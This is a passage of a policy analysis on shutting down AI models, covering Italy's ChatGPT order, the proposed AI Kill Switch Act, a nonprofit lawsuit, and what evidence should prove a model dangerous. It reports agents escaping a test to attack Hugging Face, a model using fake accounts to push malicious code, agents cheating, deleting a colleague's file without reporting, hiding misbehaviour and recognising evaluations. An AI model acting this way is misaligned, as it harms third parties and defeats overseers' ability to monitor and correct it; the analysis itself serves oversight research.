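The last column draws on OpenAI's reply as summarised in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). ChatGPT returned although OpenAI could not yet reliably correct what the chatbot produced about people, and a child could pass the age check by lying. The Garante had asked OpenAI to strengthen the age checks later, submitting a plan by 31 May and starting the checks by 30 September. In September OpenAI proposed using a firm called Yoti, which could check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

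The ninth condition, a public information campaign, caused more trouble. On 15 May OpenAI bought newspaper space and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer. The Garante objected because it had not agreed the contents in advance.

The Garante's conditions were public and had deadlines, unlike the DMV's terms for Cruise, so anyone could see which problems OpenAI had fixed and which ones the Garante had let it fix later. OpenAI restored its service before the 60-day period for a court challenge ended, so no court reviewed the emergency order.

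### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It cited OpenAI's failure to report the leak to the regulator, the lack of a legal basis for training, the absence of age checks, poor privacy information, and the disputed 2023 campaign.

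OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The appeal automatically paused the order to run a campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, its "lead authority", on cross-border matters. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally charged OpenAI. The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to Ireland's authority and kept those it considered finished. The judge ruled that the Garante should have transferred the entire case. She relied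 on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision.

Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can now pursue the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take it over. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, which would leave no authority able to punish it. The judge's reading fits the wording of the 2019 opinion, but the opinion is guidance, not legislation, and she does not explain in her judgment what would give Ireland power over the earlier conduct. No appeal by the Garante had become public by early December 2026.

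The ruling also matters for shutdown orders, because a provider may be able to change which authority has power over it while a case is under way. Florida's dog law guards against a similar problem by keeping a dangerous dog's restrictions in force when it gets a new owner, even in another part of the state. The GDPR still lets national authorities take provisional measures in an emergency, for up to three months. Italy could therefore restrict ChatGPT briefly, but it would normally have to leave a lasting order to Ireland.

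The 2023 order changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the fine did. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age checks, all introduced within weeks. Losing Italian users gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate at once, whereas it could contest a fine for years without changing anything. Such pressure does not always work. The Garante's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in place in March 2026 because the company had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements.

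The Garante could act only on data protection, and its conditions reflected that. It could make OpenAI explain its use of personal data but could not have required a better filter against malware. If a chatbot helped someone attack a water plant without misusing anyone's personal data, the Garante would have no grounds to stop it. The DMV likewise could take Cruise's cars off the road but would have no authority over the same software in a warehouse robot.

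## The AI Kill Switch Act and the lawsuit to halt frontier development

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US Department of Homeland Security a law written for stopping AI, which neither Italy's Garante nor California's DMV had. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's computers. In November, four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop five companies from developing more capable "frontier" models, the industry's term for its most advanced ones.

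### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must run an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or run a product built on such a system. It must offer the system to others online or in a similar way. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

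The revenue condition could leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. If the bill's phrase "such technology" means one particular model, Anthropic would have had no duties under the bill for Fable 5 until at least January 2027. If the phrase means large models in general, revenue from Anthropic's older models would have counted. The second reading makes more sense, and the Secretary could adopt it by rule, but a company fighting an order would argue for the first.

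The bill also seems not to cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run, though an order could not shut down those copies anyway.

### Switches and incident reports

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to write a rule requiring these companies to maintain working switches, from one that cuts off a single account to one that shuts down the whole system. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company first slows a model or disables one ability. The scheme could include moving a customer's operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That would help businesses that depend on a model the government might shut down, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). But after considering these steps, the Secretary could leave them out of the final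 rule.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary could investigate, demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The public might learn little, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

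- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

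None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

The Secretary could act only after something had already happened, so alarming test results alone would not be enough. By contrast, Canadian officials could kill ostriches on suspicion, and the European Commission could probably withdraw a model before anyone misused it. Some of the bill's supporters describe a broader power than the text contains. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the bill's passage on the companies' switches, not in the one on emergency orders.

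The bill's thresholds for the four kinds of incident are very uneven. A malfunction counts only if it kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, while concealment and loss of control count even if they cause no harm. A low threshold makes sense for a model that resists being shut down, because by the time it has killed ten people the switch may no longer work. But the bill does not limit loss of control to the examples it lists, or concealment to serious matters. Under its literal wording, an agent that hides a trivial error from a monitoring program has caused a covered incident.

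Such events may be common. The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If even a fraction of these qualified, the Secretary could find grounds for an order against almost any large provider at almost any time. The main restraint would then be the requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

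| Event | Covered incident? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deployed agent deletes a log to hide a harmless mistake from a monitor | Yes | Concealment needs no harm |
| A chatbot's wrong medical advice kills nine people | Probably not | Fewer than ten deaths, and no hidden action or unintended goal |
| Researchers find a jailbreak and report it, as Amazon's did in June 2026 | Probably not | The model did what its testers asked, and nobody reported any harm |
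| Agents escape from a test and attack another company | Disputed | The attack began in a test but did not stay there |

The bill sets no standard of proof for any of this. A Washington court reversed a county's order against the dog Maxine partly because the board that upheld the order had not identified a standard of proof. Without a standard in the statute, the Secretary could act on fairly weak evidence that a model had hidden something, and the courts would have to decide afterwards how much evidence was enough.

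### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to Perez, they set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program scoring them worked.

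Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to the attack, but the attack may not have met the bill's definition of a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

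OpenAI could use the second point to argue that the bill does not apply, but it could be a covered company even if the agents used an unreleased model. The requirement to offer technology to third parties is in the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system, and OpenAI sells access to other large models. Whether those sales meet the requirement again depends on whether "such technology" means one model or large models in general.

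On the first point, the government could argue that the agents' actions fell outside the test, even though they began during it. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term it does not define. The government probably has the stronger argument, because an exclusion meant to protect safety research should not cover attacks on third parties. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

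Even if the attack qualified, the emergency power would have done little to help Hugging Face. During the attack, nobody in government could have known which company to order to stop. Once OpenAI identified its agents, it would have had another 15 days to report the attack. The Secretary could still have made OpenAI suspend the models to prevent a second attack. A much shorter reporting deadline for attacks on outsiders would probably help more than expanding the emergency power.

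### Contesting an order

Suppose the Secretary orders a model shut down at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary has not replied by the following Monday, the request counts as refused under the bill. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, until 30 April, because the 60-day limit runs from the original order, not from the refusal.

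Because silence counts as a refusal, the Secretary cannot delay the case by never answering, but also never has to explain why the company's arguments failed. The bill does not pause the order while the court considers it, so the company would have to ask the judges for a stay. Appeals judges do not normally hear witnesses, so they would mostly rely on the evidence the department had collected and whatever the company had submitted in its first 48 hours.

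The bill gives companies more protection against fines than against shutdown orders. The Secretary can impose fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company that ignored an emergency order for a month would owe about $600 million. A shutdown order requires no prior hearing, even though the product might earn far more than that. EU courts likewise review a fine more fully than the withdrawal of a model.

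A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system has been running. This rule is sensible because it keeps the evidence that either side may need in court and allows the model to be restored if the Secretary was wrong. The company must also warn users and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this by inspection or other forensic means, so the government would not depend on a company's sworn statement as the Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum.

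But the bill has no rules for ending an order. It sets no expiry date or conditions for the model's return, and it does not require the Secretary to review the order later. If the company in the example fixed the fault on 22 March, its chance to ask for reconsideration would have passed nearly three weeks earlier. The Secretary could presumably lift the order anyway, but would not have to consider the repair. The ostrich farm was in much the same position when it wanted Canadian officials to consider how its flock had fared since the order. The bill requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress, but sets no deadline for the report.

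### Support, objections and the bill's prospects

The bill's sponsors point out that no federal law requires AI companies to be able to shut down their own models. In June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" instead. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Those voters did not necessarily support giving a cabinet secretary the power to use it.

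The bill would be a clear improvement on a private letter because it names the official who decides, lists the grounds and allows a court to review the decision. However, it would not replace the export-control power, so officials who had a suspicion but no incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's. The June jailbreak probably would not qualify as a covered incident, although Lieu's office says the bill also addresses the problems from that episode.

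DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises two practical objections. A shutdown would still depend on private companies' cooperation, and models may eventually be able to get around the switch. The fines and inspections partly address the first objection. The second is harder, and to address it Perez would also give the government emergency authority over the infrastructure AI runs on. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could give orders only to the covered company involved in the incident. That company's switches might not stop an agent that had copied itself to servers rented from another provider.

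Foreign governments worry instead that Washington could turn off AI services their countries rely on. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, and the bill's title, which uses the same phrase, will not help them do so.

In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though he would do so as part of the leadership of a new Democratic majority, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. He also faces a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits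 and incident reports. Lieu opposes a federal law that prevents states from going further.

### From a vetoed California law to a lawsuit

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, two years before Lieu's. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and like Lieu's bill it used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The state's attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, against a company that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings, which is similar to vets' complaint about breed bans.

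Without such a law, the nonprofits that sued on 12 November 2026 had to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff need not be a competitor to use it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The Alliance also supports Lieu's bill.

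According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want two injunctions. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best system on the day of the complaint. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Neither injunction would take an existing model offline. The first would freeze the five companies at different levels, so whichever had the best model in November would keep its lead over the other four, while companies outside the lawsuit could overtake all five. The judge would also need a way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another if the first is better at coding but worse at biology.

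### What the nonprofits have to prove

A private plaintiff under this law must first show that it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, as long as the organization did not spend the money on the lawsuit itself. Public officials do not have to show such a loss, and the California Attorney General and several district attorneys used the same law on the public's behalf against a magazine-subscription business.

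The nonprofits then have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The hacking claim has the firmest basis because breaking into computers is already illegal, but the companies can reply that no person intended the attacks. No statute forbids building a very intelligent machine, so the nonprofits need a broader theory for that claim, such as public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

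Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also describes agents that gained access to an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to Philadelphia police.

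The companies will have difficulty disowning their own warnings. But an executive's fear about the next few decades does not show that the next model will hurt anyone, and the incidents involved models that the injunctions would leave running. The nonprofits answer that today's systems are the least capable there will ever be and are already causing harm. That argument supports stopping more capable systems only if their capabilities improve faster than the companies' control over them.

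Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of danger persuasive but the case for this injunction much harder to make. He objects that the complaint tends to treat a company's incomplete understanding of a model as proof that the company cannot control it. He is right, and the size of the request adds to the difficulty, because California judges can refuse an injunction under this law when it would require them to settle complicated policy questions that belong to the legislature.

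### A private complaint and an agency order

An agency order under H.R. 9917 would take effect first, and the company would then have to contest it. A lawsuit is poorly suited to emergencies because it does not restrict the company until a judge grants an injunction, and the plaintiffs carry the burden of proof from the start. But it lets people outside government act when officials will not, and it can force a company to hand over internal documents and answer questions about them. A judge would also hear the evidence directly, which the D.C. Circuit would not normally do when reviewing an emergency order under Lieu's bill.

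English law lets anyone bring a civil complaint about a dangerous dog, even if they have suffered no loss, and magistrates can order the dog muzzled or kept on a lead instead of killed. But the complaint concerns one dog and what it has done, while the nonprofits' lawsuit is more like asking magistrates to forbid five breeders from ever producing a stronger dog. A suit that targeted one deployed model, presented evidence of what it had done, and requested specific safeguards would be much closer to the English procedure and probably easier to win.

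A lawsuit can also have an effect before a court rules on it. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that after this filing the company paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. By mid-November, neither Florida's request nor the nonprofits' case had produced a ruling. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

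## What should count as proof that a model is dangerous

Most dog laws specify what an official has to prove and how sure the court must be. Livestock disease law requires little more than reasonable suspicion. The AI rules and proposals usually describe a trigger but leave out the standard of proof.

| Case | Trigger | Standard of proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English civil complaint about a dog | The dog is dangerous and not under proper control | Balance of probabilities |
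| English offence of a dog dangerously out of control | Reasonable fear that the dog will injure someone | Beyond reasonable doubt, but after an injury the keeper must show that the dog is safe |
| English ban on types | The dog looks like a banned type | The court presumes it unless the keeper proves otherwise |
| English farmer shooting a dog | The dog is attacking livestock, is about to, or has just done so | Reasonable belief |
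| California dog hearing | A listed act and, before killing the dog, a significant threat | Preponderance |
| New York and Ohio dog hearings | A listed act, such as an unjustified attack | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Virginia dog hearing | A serious injury or a death | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Florida dog hearing | A listed act | None stated beyond "sufficient cause" |
| British Columbia ostriches | Bird flu in the flock, or contact with it | Suspicion with reasonable support |
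| Geronimo the alpaca | Suspected bovine tuberculosis | Suspicion that a rational minister could hold |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | "Unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | None stated |
| EU national order against an AI system | A breach of the AI Act or, for a high-risk system, a risk despite compliance | None stated |
| European Commission withdrawal of a model | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | None stated |
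| California's suspension of Cruise | Unsafe cars or misleading safety information | None stated |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | A breach of data protection law | The appearance of a breach |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident has occurred | None stated |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies | An unlawful or unfair business practice | Preponderance |

The nonprofits' lawsuit is the only AI case with an ordinary standard of proof, and that standard comes from general civil law.

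### Harm and near misses

Harm that a model has already done is the strongest evidence of danger, because the danger has appeared outside a laboratory. An authority still has to show that the model caused the harm and could do it again with its current safeguards.

Proving that a model is dangerous can be difficult. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet,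 and the test ran without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The runs are therefore strong evidence about Mythos 5 but much weaker evidence about Fable 5.

In June the US government stopped both models over a jailbreak that nobody has shown to have hurt anyone. It lifted its controls five weeks before AISI published its findings on 4 August. No shutdown order appears to have followed the AISI report, although its evidence was much better.

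Near misses are more common than disasters. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

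A catalogue like this proves that a kind of behaviour happens but not how often, because it includes only the cases somebody noticed and doesn't count the uneventful runs. But a court learns almost as much about a dog from a snap that misses a child as from a bite, and English magistrates can act on either. An AI authority should also be able to act on a near miss.

### Tests of capabilities and safeguards

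In a capability test, testers ask a model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have worded the task badly or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even a clear success on a capability test does not show that shutting the model down would make anyone safer. Anthropic found in June that eight other models could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. An authority should therefore have to compare the model with what attackers can already use, because a capability test alone is weak grounds for a shutdown order.

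Other tests measure how well safeguards withstand attacks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. Attacks succeed on 1.4% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

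Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can ban an account after the first few. A successful attack also doesn't prove that the answer would help anyone build a weapon. This kind of test is good evidence that a safeguard needs repair, which may justify limiting one kind of use while the provider fixes it.

### Tests of behaviour, and models that recognise them

Behavioural tests show what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

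The rate of cheating on office chores ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across the 20 models. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and developers cannot easily train a model to pass the scenarios because Gray Swan keeps them private. A regulator could reasonably examine the models with the highest rates first. But nobody knows how to convert these rates into a probability of disaster, so the ranking alone could not justify a shutdown.

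*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models UK AISI checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI uses another language model as a monitor to look for cheating in the records of each run. Because the monitor can miss cases, UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

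Good test results prove less than bad ones. If a model behaves well in every one of *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To show with that confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, a model that people use ten million times a day could misbehave almost 1,000 times a day.

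This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with it in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5% of the runs it takes for real work. It will cheat in 1% of tests, a fifth of its rate in ordinary use.

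Experts with full access to the records can disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

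A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly makes its good results less reliable. A model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it can behave that way, even if it thought the situation was simulated. An authority should treat a pass as weak evidence that leaves the earlier suspicion largely in place, much as vets treat a negative skin test on an alpaca.

### Who holds the evidence

The provider usually holds the most useful evidence. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs and reported three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic found these runs only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million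 records and found nothing else as serious.

No outsider could have done that search. The company deserves credit for publishing the result, but it missed one of the four break-ins on its first attempt, and other companies may disclose less. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board.

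A provider's conclusions need more scrutiny than its records. Anthropic argued in its August report that misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training.

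The METR reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, which contained examples missing from the public one, and those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A regulator relying on the public version would have been too reassured. The report's conclusion also holds only for a short time, because it depends on limits that each new model may exceed.

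METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning on another subject, the risk from AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

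### What embedded evaluators change

For its October review, METR had only Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Under the arrangement announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff now have access similar to an employee's and publish their own assessments. Six of them use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can still require some redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

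More access has so far produced evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement about how to interpret it.

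Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. An evaluator who publishes only a verdict therefore can't prove its competence, and a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anybody noticing. Cotra's argument is stronger for scientific debate than for emergencies, where publishing a working attack would help attackers. A judge or a regulator could examine such evidence in private.

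Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The comparison with bank examiners supports this criticism, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it is more independent than Gyges allows, but they don't give it any power to stop a model. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to see the evidence on which a stop would be based. An embedded evaluator could then alert officials, who could check the unredacted evidence themselves.

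Whistleblowers can reveal that records exist. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess the most serious AI risks when they report a danger to the authorities. But an employee may know only some of the facts, or may have a grievance. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a call in July 2026 for an international ability to slow AI development. A general warning like that contains no specific fact for an official to check.

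In the ostrich case, inspectors treated an anonymous tip as a reason to take samples, not to kill the birds. Similarly, in Florida v. J.L. (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous report of a young man with a gun did not by itself justify police stopping and searching him. The Court did not decide whether a report of a bomb would need the same support. A specific tip about an AI model should allow officials to demand records, but without corroboration it should not be enough for a shutdown.

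### Waiting for the first bite

A rule based on a history of bites suits dogs fairly well because most first bites are survivable. Keepers learn from them, and courts get reliable evidence with tolerable harm. The same reasoning fails for an AI model if its first serious harm could be an attack on a power grid. The AI Kill Switch Act would come too late in such a case because it requires an incident first.

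Supporters of a history requirement reasonably worry that if officials can act on a prediction, they can act against any company they dislike, because the company cannot disprove a forecast. They can point to the June order, for which the government never published its evidence.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote and Politico published in October 2026 is meant to let officials act before any harm occurs while limiting their discretion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model over a "foreseeable and imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

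Requiring "imminent" danger is a problem because a model that can design a dangerous virus may do no harm until somebody asks it to design one, and by then a shutdown order may be useless. A better trigger would be a demonstrated event, such as a near miss or a dangerous result that a second team can reproduce. An order could then come before the first disaster, and the provider would still have something specific to dispute.

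### Judging a model by its family

Copies of Fable 5 are identical, as was the software in Cruise's taxis, so a flaw in one copy is evidence about all of them. Dogs of one breed vary, and the English presumption about banned types places the burden of that variation on keepers.

A brand or generation is a much worse way to define a type. Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within days of each other, and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ban on "Gemini models" would treat a model that rarely cheats like one that cheats most of the time. OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models had much closer rates, at 0.8% and 1.1%. Since related models are only sometimes alike, evidence against one can justify testing another but not shutting it down.

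Broad types are still useful for deciding which models to examine. The EU's computing-power threshold for systemic risk, for example, triggers extra duties but doesn't take a model off the market. To stop a whole group of models, an authority should have to show that they share the specific cause of the danger, such as the same weights or the same faulty safeguard.

### A blanket ban in court

American courts faced a similar dispute after the oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. The well was still leaking on 28 May when the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. His order stopped work on 33 wells that other companies were drilling with permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied such rigs, asked a federal court in Louisiana to block the order.

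On 22 June 2010, in Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar, Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction against the Interior Department's six-month ban on deepwater drilling, imposed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. He accepted that the disaster was grave but found that the department had not connected it to the other 33 wells. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The department's report also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the ban, but several of them said publicly that they had not.

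The case for the drilling ban was stronger than the government's report made it look. Nobody yet knew why the well's blowout preventer, the last barrier against a spill, had failed, and other rigs relied on similar equipment. The fleet that would have to clean up a second spill was busy with the first. Proof that a particular rig was dangerous might have come only after it had failed too. Perez treats the ban as an example of how poorly courts and agencies cope with catastrophes that unfold faster than evidence can be gathered.

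Salazar issued a new ban on 12 July, which he explained more fully and defined by equipment instead of depth. He lifted it in October. The second definition was better because rigs with the same type of equipment could share a fault, whereas officials could learn little about a rig from depth alone. Feldman's question about aeroplanes was partly answered in 2019, when the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Those aircraft shared a design, and investigators had evidence linking the crashes.

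An authority can't always wait for proof about each model, as those who would act on credible risk argue, but those who demand individual proof are right that a frightening event elsewhere is not enough. Perez quotes a June statement in which Anthropic made the demand for individual proof about its own models, asking for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Hornbeck won because the general law on agency decisions required Salazar to give adequate reasons. Export-control orders are exempt from that requirement, so Anthropic could not have used Hornbeck's argument in June.

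### How likely the danger has to be

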